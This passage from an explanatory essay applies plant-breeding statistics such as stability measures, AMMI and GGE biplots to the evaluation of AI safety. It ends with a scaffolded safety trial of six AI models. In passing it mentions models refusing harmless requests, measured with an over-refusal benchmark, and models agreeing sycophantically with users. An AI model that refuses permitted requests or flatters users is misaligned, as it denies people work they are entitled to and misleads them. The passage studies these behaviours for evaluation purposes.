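Hardy and colleagues then re-ranked the models on an estimate of general ability that adjusted for contributor and type. The new order correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The overall correlation is high largely because of the wide range of models on the leaderboard, and it is weak evidence about the ranking of the few at the top, which people are most likely to choose between.

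Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether the order of two models within one percentage point of each other depends on which items a benchmark contains. Using models from half of the owners, they looked for items on which some model families did better than their overall ability would predict. They discarded the half of the items with the largest such differences, reweighted the rest to restore the original mix of topics and difficulty, and scored the other owners' models on them. As a control, they also cut each benchmark to the same length by removing items at random.

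The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of near-tied pairs from different families reversed, compared with 11% to 25% after random cuts. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third reversed after either kind of cut, so those reversals look like ordinary noise from a shorter test. On the other four, a good part of the reversals came from interaction between model families and items.

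A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Anand tested AI graders on article summaries that human experts had also graded. Going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts improved much less, and the AI graders' top three matched the experts' top three only slightly more often than chance. If graders share a bias, such as one toward long answers, it will affect their rankings consistently.

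### Few models, many of them related

The main weakness of these methods for AI safety is that V(G) has to be estimated from differences between models, and most safety evaluations compare only a few. Suppose six models in four contexts give an estimated coefficient of 0.72. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.96. Doubling the number of contexts narrows it only to about 0.17 to 0.95, because there are still only six models. With forty varieties in eight environments, which is ordinary for a crop trial, the interval around the same estimate would be about 0.57 to 0.83. The coefficient of 0.251 for a set of safety benchmarks calls for the same caution, because it also comes from six models in four set-ups.

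Any variance component estimated from only three or four cases has this problem. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in severity between the three AI examiners was 0.077, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

One way to avoid this problem is to report the minimum detectable difference, which is how large a difference between two models must be to be distinguished from error. It is about 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), which does not include V(G). In Anand's data, its interval was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems was more than 100%. With one grader and 80 questions, the minimum detectable difference on MT-Bench was 0.54 points on the five-point scale. Anand found 17 published papers claiming improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than this. The threshold may be too strict for some of them, because the formula assumes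 two unrelated systems. A model and its improved version probably appeal to the same graders, which would make the difference between them less noisy.

Relatedness also distorts V(G). If the true effects of several models have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance among them is on average a fifth of that among unrelated models. An analyst who overlooks this will conclude that models in general differ very little. The opposite mistake is to count hundreds of near-copies as independent evidence. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models.

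Breeders have the same difficulty, since most of their candidates are siblings or cousins, and they handle it with a kinship matrix. This table shows how much genetic material each pair of lines shares, calculated from pedigrees or DNA markers. Breeders then assume that the covariance between the effects of two lines is V(G) multiplied by their kinship, so close relatives count as partly overlapping evidence. Each line's estimate also draws on data from its relatives. If a line has only one plot but its siblings yield well at many sites, its estimate goes up. The same approach works for interaction, on the assumption that relatives respond alike to a change of environment. The fruit-fly study described earlier used genetic similarity in this way to tell interaction from error.

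Nobody has an equivalent of DNA markers for AI models. The ancestry of an open model is often public, but companies rarely disclose which earlier model a new one was built from, or whether they trained it on another model's answers. Testers could estimate how closely two models are related by how similarly they answer a set of questions. That would be partly circular if the questions resembled the safety test, whereas a breeder's markers are independent of yield. Zheng and Yang used a simpler safeguard when they compared rankings: they kept only one model for each combination of owner and family. This still left them at least 204 models on every benchmark, but the same rule might leave only two in a safety evaluation that covers six models from two developers.

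## What it means for performance to be stable

Heritability describes a whole set of varieties, but breeders also want to know which individual varieties perform consistently across environments, a quality they call stability. Becker and Léon distinguished two concepts of stability in 1988, and *A comparison of statistical methods for assessing winter wheat grain yield stability* uses their distinction to sort the many measures that breeders have proposed. A variety is stable in the static sense if it yields the same everywhere, and in the dynamic sense if its yield rises and falls with the average of all the varieties in the trial.

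Static and dynamic stability conflict whenever some environments are better than others. Suppose the average yield is 9 tonnes per hectare at one site and 7 at another. A variety that yields 8 at both has perfect static stability. But it yields a tonne less than average at the good site and a tonne more at the poor one. This interaction is large, so the variety's dynamic stability is low.

### The main measures

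The usual static measure is the environmental variance, which is the variance of one variety's yields across environments:

**environmental variance = Σ(Y − variety mean)² / (n − 1)**

Y is the variety's yield in one environment, n is the number of environments, and the sum runs over all of them. A variety with zero variance has the same yield in every environment.

Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, fitted a straight line for each variety instead. They grew 277 barley varieties for several seasons at three sites in South Australia and used the average yield of all the varieties to grade each site and season. The slope of a variety's yield against that average is:

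**slope = Σ(Y × I) / ΣI²**

Here I is the average yield in that environment minus the overall mean. When the average rises by one tonne, a variety with a slope of 1 gains one tonne, a variety with a slope of 2 gains two, and a variety with a slope of 0 doesn't change. A breeder who wants dynamic stability therefore looks for slopes near 1, and one who wants static stability looks for slopes near 0. Finlay and Wilkinson measured yield on a logarithmic scale because it made the relationships straighter. Their highest-yielding varieties had slopes close to 0.8, which on that scale means their yield rose by about 74% when the average doubled.

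Two varieties can have the same slope even if one's yields lie close to its regression line and the other's scatter widely around it. Eberhart and Russell (1966), in *Stability Parameters for Comparing Varieties*, therefore added a second measure, the deviation from regression. To calculate it, the analyst squares the distances between the variety's yields and its line, divides their sum by n − 2, where n is the number of environments, and subtracts an estimate of plot error. Lin, Binns and Lefkovitch (1986) classified closeness to the line as a separate type of stability.

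Wricke's ecovalence, from 1962, does not need a line. It is the sum of a variety's squared interactions:

**ecovalence = Σ(Y − variety mean − environment mean + overall mean)²**

A variety with an ecovalence of zero differs from the average yield by the same amount in every environment. Ecovalence also equals (slope − 1)² × ΣI² plus the sum of squared distances from the line, so a variety can have a high ecovalence because its slope is far from 1 or because its yields scatter widely around the line.

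Lin and Binns's superiority measure, from 1988, compares each variety with the best one in each environment, whose yield is M:

**superiority measure = Σ(Y − M)² / 2n**

Lower values are better, and a variety with the highest yield in every environment scores zero, however much that yield varies. *Revisiting superiority and stability metrics of cultivar performances using genomic data* points out that one very poor result adds more to the score than several slightly poor ones, because the formula squares the shortfalls.

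The next table applies these measures to the invented yields from the first section, in which variety A had the highest yield at the wet site and the lowest at the dry one.

| | Variety A | Variety B | Variety C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean yield | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Environmental variance | 2.59 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Slope | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Deviation from regression (before subtracting error) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
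| Ecovalence | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Superiority measure | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

C has the smallest variance, and its yields lie exactly on its regression line. B has the slope nearest 1 and the smallest ecovalence. A has the best superiority measure, although its yield varies most. A breeder could therefore call any of the three the most stable.

### Weaknesses of the measures

A single extreme environment can determine the slope. Suppose four sites average 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6 tonnes, and a fifth averages 8.8. A variety yields 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0 tonnes at the first four sites, and 8.8 at the fifth. Its slope over all five sites is 0.98, and the line accounts for 95% of the variation in its yield, so it seems to follow the average closely. But its slope over the first four sites is −1, because its yield falls there as the average rises.

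*Developing high-quality value-added cereals for organic systems in the US Upper Midwest* describes a similar result in a trial of organic winter wheat. The trial had ten environments, including two extremely high-yielding seasons at Madison, Wisconsin. With all ten, the line accounted for 92% of the variation in each of the two commercial check varieties. Without the two extreme seasons, the figures fell to 19% and 30%, and the varieties' slopes spread further apart.

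Slopes and ecovalences also depend on which other varieties are in the trial. The slopes must average exactly 1, so they cannot show that all the varieties are too sensitive to drought. In a trial of three varieties, each variety's own yield counts for a third of each environment's average. FAO's *Measures of yield stability and reliability* gives the example of a disease-resistant variety grown among susceptible ones. Where the disease occurs, the susceptible varieties lose yield and the resistant one doesn't, so the resistant variety has a large interaction and appears unstable. Its environmental variance is unaffected by the other varieties because it depends only on the variety's own yields.

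Lin, Binns and Lefkovitch had a different objection to the deviation from regression, which they regarded as a measure of how well a straight line describes a variety's response. They argued that the deviation adds nothing useful when the line fits well, and that breeders should use a measure that doesn't assume a line, such as ecovalence, when it fits badly. FAO's summary of earlier studies supports them, since it found that the deviation had little or no repeatability from one set of trials to another. Environmental variance was moderately repeatable, usually more so than the dynamic measures, but every stability measure was distinctly less repeatable than mean yield.

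Breeders need many environments to estimate the variance of a variety's yield, and FAO recommends about eight or more. Even with eight independent environments and normally distributed yields, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 times the estimate. With four, it runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times. A tester who ran an AI model in four deployment contexts would know its average performance better than its stability.

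A stable variety can also perform badly. FAO's *Objective and analysed information* describes a hypothetical variety that yields just above zero in every environment and so has excellent static stability. A variety that always yields the least, by the same margin, has perfect dynamic stability.

### Seventeen statistics for seven wheat varieties

The winter-wheat comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters with real data. Breeders in Siberia grew seven varieties for three seasons, each season with and without strips of mustard, which trap snow and so keep the soil moist into early summer. This gave six environments, all on the fields of one institute. The analysts ranked the varieties by mean yield and by 17 stability statistics.

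| Criterion | Best variety |
| --- | --- |
| Highest mean yield | Novosibirskaya 3 |
| Smallest environmental variance | Novosibirskaya 32 |
| Slope nearest 1 | Novosibirskaya 3 |
| Smallest ecovalence | Novosibirskaya 51 |
| Steadiest rank, after adjustment for mean yield | Novosibirskaya 40 |

Novosibirskaya 32 had the smallest variance and the lowest mean yield of the seven varieties. It came first on six statistics based on variance and last on several others, including the slope and the superiority measure. Some of the disagreements in the table may be noise because there were so few environments, but this one is expected from the definitions. A low-yielding variety that responds little to good conditions has a small variance, a slope well below 1 and a large shortfall from the best variety at good sites.

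The 17 statistics gave at most 12 different rankings, because ecovalence gave the same ranking as two others and three further pairs matched exactly. The study advises against using the superiority measure to judge stability, because it mostly follows mean yield. That is a fair objection to using it to measure consistency, but it may not matter to a breeder who mainly wants yield.

Other trials vary in how far the measures agree. In *Assessing the Stability of Herbicide-Tolerant Lentil Accessions*, environmental variance and the superiority measure ranked lines in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.60. But in *Ascertaining yield and grain protein content stability in wheat genotypes*, Tanin, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested 13 wheat lines at four sites in Punjab over two years. They found much the same best lines whether they used slopes, ecovalence or methods with several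 interaction axes.

### The safety-first rule

Only the superiority measure takes account of how high the yield is, so a breeder using any of the others still has to decide how much yield to give up for more stability. *Selection of Stable Cultivars Using a Safety-First Rule* (Eskridge, 1990) takes a solution from economics, where researchers had studied how people invest when a bad outcome could bankrupt them. A subsistence farmer is in a similar position, because a very poor harvest may mean hunger and a very good one doesn't make up for it.

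One version of the rule comes from Roy, who published it in 1952. The breeder sets a floor and chooses the variety least likely to fall below it. If yields follow a normal distribution, that is the variety with the largest value of:

**(mean − floor) / standard deviation**

Suppose the floor is 70. A variety with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10 averages one standard deviation above the floor, so it fails in about 16% of environments. A variety with a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 4 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the floor, so it fails in about 7%. The breeder should choose the second, although its average is lower.

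Which variety is better depends on the floor. With a floor of 75, the first variety fails in about 31% of environments and the second in about 40%, so the first is better. The two are equally likely to fail at a floor of about 73.3.

Eskridge applied a different version, which Kataoka proposed in 1963. Here the breeder sets an acceptable chance of failure, calculates the yield that each variety falls below with that probability, and chooses the variety for which this yield is highest. For a 5% chance, the yield is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, or 63.6 for the first variety and 69.4 for the second.

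Eskridge tested this version on 12 maize varieties grown at 15 locations around the world. Ferke(1) and Ikenne(1) had almost identical means of 4.69 and 4.68 tonnes per hectare, but Ikenne(1) varied less, and its 5% limit was 2.83 tonnes, compared with 2.24 for Ferke(1). Pirsabak(1) had the lowest mean, at 3.86 tonnes, yet its limit of 2.26 put it fourth, just above Ferke(1). Eskridge suggests that it matured early, which would reduce both its yield and its variation.

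These figures use environmental variance. Eskridge also built the index with three dynamic measures instead, and Pirsabak(1) came last on all three. Anyone using the rule must therefore still choose a definition of stability. Eskridge thought environmental variance might not be very meaningful across sites as diverse as those of a whole continent, where most of the variation comes from differences between places rather than from the variety. The index also has the large sampling error of the variance, and breeders may find it hard to learn how much risk their farmers will accept.

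### Stability for a safety requirement

A safety requirement such as a pass rate of at least 90% in every context calls for a static definition of stability, because a drop that all the models share can still breach the requirement, as in the earlier example of three models given tools. The winter-wheat comparison quotes Becker and Léon, who similarly recommended the static concept for traits whose levels "have to be maintained at all costs", such as disease resistance and winter hardiness.

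Dynamic measures can rate the safest model as the least stable. Suppose three AI models have pass rates of 98%, 97% and 99% in plain conversation. With access to tools, the first two fall to 70% and 71%, while the third stays at 99%. The ecovalences are 50, 32 and 162, so the third model appears by far the least stable, for the same reason as the disease-resistant variety. Dynamic measures can still help a tester find which models respond unusually to a change of context.

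Static stability also has less of a downside in safety than in farming. A variety that yields the same everywhere doesn't take advantage of good land and good seasons, and FAO notes that private breeders in favourable regions may prefer the dynamic concept. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that scores 99% everywhere could gain at most one percentage point in the easy contexts.

But low variance is not enough for safety. A model that passes 85% of tests in every context has no variance but always misses a 90% requirement, while one with pass rates of 91%, 95% and 99% varies but always meets it. Roy's version of the safety-first rule handles both cases because it combines the average and the variation with the floor. Eskridge preferred Kataoka's version partly because Roy's ranking can change when every variety has the same extra production cost. That sensitivity is appropriate for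 a safety requirement, since lowering every model's pass rate by ten points brings all of them closer to the floor.

The normal distribution can mislead testers, however. Suppose a model passes 99% of tests in 19 contexts and 59% in a twentieth. Its mean is 97% and its standard deviation is about 9 points. A normal curve with those values puts about 22% of contexts below 90%, when the true figure is 5%. It also puts the chance of a result as low as 59% at about one in 100,000. It is safer to count the contexts below the floor directly, weighted by how much people use them, and to report how far below it they are.

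Counting failures directly requires testing many contexts, because failures may be rare. If a model falls below the floor in 5% of contexts, a tester who samples four at random will see no failures 81% of the time. With 20 contexts, the tester will still see none 36% of the time.

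## Grouping environments in which the same varieties win

A variety with a high ecovalence does unusually well in some environments and unusually badly in others, but the ecovalence doesn't show which ones. The full table of interactions does, but for 40 varieties at 20 sites it has 800 entries, many of them mostly noise. Breeders therefore look for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the table, and then for groups of environments in which the same varieties do best.

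### AMMI step by step

The best-known method is AMMI (additive main effects and multiplicative interaction). The analyst first subtracts the main effects of varieties and environments, leaving the interactions, such as variety A's −0.7 at the dry site in the table of invented yields.

The second step is a singular value decomposition, a standard piece of matrix algebra that rewrites a table as a sum of simpler tables, called axes. Within an axis, every entry is a score for its row multiplied by a score for its column. The first axis accounts for as much of the squared interaction as one such product can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. In words, the equation given by dos Santos, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Additive Main Effects and Multiplicative Interaction Models Using Tensor Regression*, is:

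**cell mean = overall mean + variety effect + environment effect + Σ(strength × variety score × environment score) + error**

The sum runs over the axes, and each axis has its own strength. Analysts often multiply both sets of scores by the square root of the strength, so that the interaction is simply one score times the other. The first axis of the invented yields then has these scores:

| Variety | Score | Site | Score |
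| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.85 | Wet | 0.61 |
| B | −0.32 | Middling | 0.21 |
| C | −0.52 | Dry | −0.82 |

For variety A at the dry site, the product is 0.85 × −0.82 = −0.70, which matches the actual interaction. This one axis accounts for 96% of the squared interactions.

Third, the analyst decides how many axes to keep. Keeping them all reproduces the original table, including its noise. FAO describes a method by Hugh Gauch, AMMI's leading proponent, in which the analyst randomly divides the replicate plots in each cell into two parts, fits models with zero, one, two or more axes to one part, and checks which model best predicts the other. Predictions usually improve with the first axis or two and then get worse as more are added. The analyst then refits the chosen model to all the plots.

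Significance tests can keep many more axes. In *Stability and adaptability of grain yield in quinoa genotypes*, Jokarfard, Rabiei and colleagues (2024) found six significant axes in a trial of 40 quinoa lines in eight Iranian environments. The sixth accounted for only 4.3% of the interaction. Because the trial's error was so small, even a minor axis can be real, but it may be specific to those eight environments.

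Finally, the analyst finds the winner in each environment by adding each variety's mean to its modelled interaction, leaving out the environment effect because it does not change the ranking. At the dry site, this gives 7.8 for A, 8.3 for B and 7.9 for C, so B wins there, while A wins at the other two sites. In the model, A and B would tie at a site with a score of −0.43, so the analyst recommends A for sites above that score and B for sites below it.

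FAO reports a test of zone-specific variety recommendations for lucerne in northern Italy. A one-axis model of ten locations suggested three zones with different best varieties. In later trials, the varieties recommended for two of the zones yielded 6% and 3% more in those zones than the varieties with the best averages across all sites.

### GGE biplots and the dispute with AMMI

GGE stands for genotype plus genotype-by-environment interaction. The analyst subtracts only the environment means, so each entry contains the variety effect as well as the interaction. Variety A's entry at the dry site is 6.8 − 7.0 = −0.2, its distance below the average there. The analyst decomposes this table and plots the first two axes on a graph called a biplot, with a point for every variety and every environment.

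To find the winners, the analyst joins the outermost varieties into a polygon and draws a line from the origin at right angles to each side. These lines divide the graph into sectors. The variety at the polygon's corner in each sector is the predicted winner in all the environments in that sector.

Several analysts have used the same table of yields for 18 winter wheat varieties at nine sites in Ontario, reprinted in *Biplot Analysis of Genotype × Environment Interaction* (Yang, Crossa and colleagues, 2009). Five varieties had the highest observed yield at one or more sites. The GGE biplot reduces these five winners to two, with G18 winning at two sites and G8 at the other seven.

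Gauch questioned the legitimacy of GGE in a 2006 review. Yan, Kang and colleagues replied in *GGE biplot vs. AMMI analysis of genotype-by-environment data* (2007) that a breeder needs variety effects and interaction together to find winners, and that AMMI also has to recombine them to do this. They added that a two-axis GGE biplot explains more of the combined variation than the usual AMMI graph, which plots variety means against one interaction axis. They also thought AMMI's supporters overstated how much accuracy breeders gain by choosing the number of axes carefully.

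Gauch, Piepho and Annicchiarico (2008) answered in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Trials by AMMI and GGE* that AMMI with two interaction axes always explains more than GGE with two axes. They added that GGE can be less accurate than even one-axis AMMI when GGE's second axis is mostly noise.

Both claims about explained variation are correct because of the number of terms in each model. One-axis AMMI describes the combined variation with two terms (the variety means and one axis), two-axis GGE uses the two terms that explain the most variation, and two-axis AMMI uses three terms. But a model can explain more of the variation by fitting more of the noise, so neither claim shows which method predicts better. For the Ontario wheat, one-axis AMMI and two-axis GGE gave the same two groups of sites. The number of axes mattered more than the choice between these two models, since AMMI models with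 two to eight axes gave between three and six groups.

Yang and colleagues objected to both camps because analysts were recommending varieties based on where points fell on a graph, without measuring how uncertain those positions were. They recalculated the Ontario biplot 10,000 times, each time drawing 18 varieties at random from the original 18, with repeats allowed. Varieties G8 and G18 differ mainly on the second axis, but their 95% intervals there overlapped, running from −1.04 to 1.63 for G8 and from −0.97 to 0.87 for G18. They concluded that the statistics did not support the claimed crossover.

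That conclusion may be too strong. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant, and the intervals are too wide if the axis, whose direction is arbitrary, flips between recalculations. In the original table, G18 yielded 1.10 and 0.84 tonnes per hectare more than G8 at its two sites, and G8 led by up to 1.00 tonne elsewhere. Testing those gaps directly against plot error would be more informative. The general warning still holds, though, and Bayesian versions of AMMI can now be used to draw regions of uncertainty around the points.

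### Factor-analytic models for incomplete tables

AMMI and GGE need a complete table, but breeders drop poor varieties and add new ones every year. In *Plant Variety Selection Using Interaction Classes*, Smith, Norman and colleagues (2021) analysed 622 wheat varieties in 73 Australian environments from 2014 to 2017. They wanted to compare 96 of them, but only 27 of those 96 were trialled in all four years.

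A factor-analytic mixed model describes a variety's performance in an environment as a sum of products of variety and environment scores, plus a remainder specific to that environment. It treats the variety scores as random draws from a population and estimates them from whatever individual plots are available. If varieties have ranked similarly in two environments, a result in one helps predict performance in the other, even for a variety that nobody grew there. Varieties with little data get predictions closer to the average.

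Four factors accounted for 74% of the variation in variety effects, and the first accounted for 47.5%. Every environment had a positive score on the first factor, so that factor alone could change the size of the gaps between varieties but not their order. The other three factors had positive scores in some environments and negative scores in others, which produced the crossovers in rank.

Smith and colleagues then sorted the environments into eight groups, each with the same pattern of signs. The average correlation between environments was 0.84 to 0.92 within groups and as low as 0.35 between them. One variety, LRPB Trojan, ranked first in one group and near the middle in another. These correlations leave out the quarter of the variation that the factors didn't capture, so they overstate how similar the environments in a group are.

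Some locations changed groups from one year to the next. The location coded L20 was in the same group in three of the four years, but L10 was in a different group every year. A farmer near L10 could not have used the groups to choose a variety for the next season.

### When to split a region

A mega-environment is a group of environments in which the same varieties repeatedly do best. Gauch and Zobel (1997), in *Identifying Mega-Environments and Targeting Genotypes*, concluded from early results that a few mega-environments are often enough to raise yields. The same varieties must keep winning from year to year for the grouping to be useful, because farmers choose seed before they know the weather. Most of the interaction in the German cereal trials was specific to one site in one season, so a map of winners from a single year will mostly show patterns specific to that year.

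Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of spring wheat trials in Alberta from 1981 to 2002. Every year, the biplots showed which varieties won in each part of the province, but the pattern did not repeat from year to year, and the analysts advised against dividing the province.

Oats in Quebec are a more favourable case. Yan plotted 67 trials from 2013 to 2019 and marked each location at the average position of its trials. The locations formed two separate clusters, which did not quite follow the province's climate zones, since La Pocatière grouped with sites from a different zone. Akina and Nicolas were the top two varieties in both clusters, with Akina first in one and Nicolas first in the other. Because the same two varieties led both clusters and the correlation between the clusters was 0.65, the benefit of separate recommendations is probably small.

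The choice of boundary also matters. According to Yan, Atlin and colleagues tested whether eastern and western Canada were separate mega-environments for barley and concluded that they were not. A later analysis of the same data, with the boundary between Saskatchewan and Manitoba, showed two clear groups. An analyst who searches the data for the best boundary will tend to exaggerate the difference across it, so the boundary should be tested on data from new seasons.

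*LG biplot* (Yan, 2019) introduced a method that works even when each year's trials use entirely different varieties. It correlates the locations within each year, then identifies groupings that recur across years. A similar method would suit AI testers because developers replace models so often. Testers could check whether the same deployment contexts group together in successive model generations, even if no model stays in use long enough to be tested twice.

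The cost of splitting is that each group has fewer trials. Within a group, the heritability of a variety mean becomes:

**[V(G) + V(G × group)] / [V(G) + V(G × group) + V(remaining GE)/e + V(error)/(er)]**

V(G × group) is the part of the interaction that all environments in a group share. It moves into the numerator, which raises the ratio, but e now counts only the environments in that group.

The table uses the earlier figures of V(G) = 4, V(GE) = 6 and V(error) = 20, with three plots at each of eight sites, and assumes that the sites form two groups of four. The last column compares choosing the best varieties separately in each group with choosing them once using their averages across all eight sites.

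| V(G × group), out of 6 | Heritability within a group | Expected yield gain from choosing separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% smaller |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | about equal |
| 3 | 0.74 | 7% larger |

Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the groups account for more than about a quarter of the interaction. Atlin and colleagues similarly warned against splitting when the interaction between varieties and subregions is small relative to V(G).

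Yan estimated that breeders in Quebec needed about 8.4 sites to reach a heritability of 0.75 within a year if the region was left undivided. Treated separately, the two clusters needed 7.3 and 4.6 sites, or nearly 12 in total, and breeders had 9.6 on average. Because the clusters are correlated, trials in one still provide information about the other, so breeders can use a mixed model to give those trials less weight instead of discarding them.

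### Wide and specific adaptation

Breeders also disagree about whether to aim for one variety that does well almost everywhere or a different one for each kind of environment. The best-known advocate of wide adaptation is Norman Borlaug, whose programme in Mexico became part of CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre. He grew alternate generations of wheat at an irrigated site near sea level and a rainy one in the highlands, and kept the lines that did well at both. These wheats were insensitive to day length, so farmers could grow them at many latitudes. India and Pakistan imported the seed in the 1960s, and their wheat harvests rose by more than half between 1965 and 1970. The spread of these varieties is strong evidence that wide adaptation is possible, but farmers also used more fertilizer and irrigation, so the larger harvests can't be credited to breeding alone.

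Salvatore Ceccarelli, who bred barley for dry areas of Syria, argued for specific adaptation. FAO's *Indications based on predicted yield gains* summarizes an experiment in which Ceccarelli and colleagues selected lines either within one of two subregions or across both, then grew the selected lines again.

| How the lines were selected | Yield in dry subregion (t/ha) | Yield in favourable subregion (t/ha) |
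| --- | --- | --- |
| In the dry subregion | 0.73 | 4.36 |
| In the favourable subregion | 0.52 | 4.39 |
| Across both | 0.67 | 4.39 |
| Control varieties, for comparison | 0.70 | 4.31 |

Selection across both subregions did as well as selection specifically for the favourable one, but in the dry subregion it produced lines that yielded slightly less than the existing varieties. A likely reason is that yields differ by more tonnes on good land, so an average in tonnes mostly reflects performance there. An average safety score has the same weakness, because it mostly reflects the deployment contexts in which models differ most.

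The margins over the control varieties are only a few hundredths of a tonne. A firmer result is that on dry land, lines selected there yielded 40% more than lines selected on good land. *Genotype by Environment Interaction and International Breeding Programs* concludes that repeated selection at a few sites tends to eliminate lines suited to conditions missing from those sites, and that international centres should hand selection over to national breeders earlier.

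The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Irrigation and fertilizer make distant fields more alike, which reduces the interaction between varieties and regions, while drought on poor land increases it.

### A single axis for AI capability

Most AI developers follow something like the strategy of wide adaptation, since they release one model for many uses. That is easier to justify if a model that does well in one context generally does well in the others. Capability researchers often assume a strong form of this. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model one ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

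**expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−slope × (ability − difficulty)])**

Converting the score to log-odds turns the right-hand side into slope × ability − slope × difficulty. The first term is a model score multiplied by a benchmark score, and the second is the same for every model, like an environment effect. This is GGE with a single axis. It also resembles the Finlay–Wilkinson line, except that the slope belongs to the benchmark instead of the model being tested. As with factor-analytic models, the table can have gaps, so Ho and colleagues could put models on one scale even though the models had not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

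When all the slopes are positive, a model with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so a one-axis index cannot represent a crossover. Any crossovers in the data end up in the residuals. *From family trials to genomic mate allocation*, a 2026 review of sugarcane breeding, warns that single-factor models of crop trials can likewise miss changes of rank and make varieties seem more widely adapted than they are.

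A single axis describes some capability data well. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. If every correlation equalled the median, one axis would account for about 92% of the variation in standardized scores.

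This figure probably overstates how well one axis would describe differences between leading models in actual use. All the questions had the same format. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, most derived from a few base models, and their sizes ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters. Such a wide range of ability raises correlations, as it did for the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues re-ranked.

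Both works studied capability, so they do not show that a single axis fits safety measures. One reason to expect a worse fit is that a more cautious model may refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Its score could then rise on one test and fall on another, so the two tests would need slopes of opposite sign.

Evidence from a small safety trial would also be hard to interpret. If the trial tested six models in four set-ups, AMMI would have at most three interaction axes, and the first would account for about 60% of the interaction on average even if all of it were noise.

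## A trial of six AI models in four deployment set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a safety trial of six AI models, laid out much like a crop trial. Every model answered the same questions in four deployment set-ups, so the results form a table of models by set-ups. The models were current in February 2026 and came from six developers: Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

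### The design

With direct access, the model received the benchmark's instructions and one question, and answered in a single call. The other three set-ups used scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and using tools (a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's text). In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model checked the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the task into sub-questions and answered each in a separate call that contained only that sub-question. A final call, which included the original question, combined the answers.

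The questions came from four benchmarks. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think.

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe | Safe answers with direct access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 800 | Giving the correct answer rather than a stereotyped one, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't say | 90.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% |
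| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 that only sound harmful | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that differs from the user's opinion | 33.8% |

Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program could read the chosen letter. Another AI model graded the XSTest and OR-Bench answers after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them.

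Gringras pre-registered the trial, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The plan set a margin of two percentage points for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct access. Gringras correctly predicted that the multi-agent critic would reduce sycophancy, with a gain of 2.1 points, but was badly wrong in predicting that no scaffold would affect TruthfulQA scores. Gringras departed from the plan by adding Mistral after registering and by replacing the planned statistical model with a simpler one.

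Of the 62,808 answers in the full design, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 on the sycophancy benchmark that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Excluding them left Gemini 3 Pro with three benchmarks rather than four.

### Average effects and opposite shifts

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic met the pre-registered standard for equivalence to direct access. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

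These averages combine very different results on individual benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, but raised it by about 8 on the refusal benchmark. The critic had almost no effect on average because a gain of about 4 points on TruthfulQA offset a loss of about 8 on BBQ.

They also conceal differences between models. The table shows the percentage of non-sycophantic answers for the five models with valid data.

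| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

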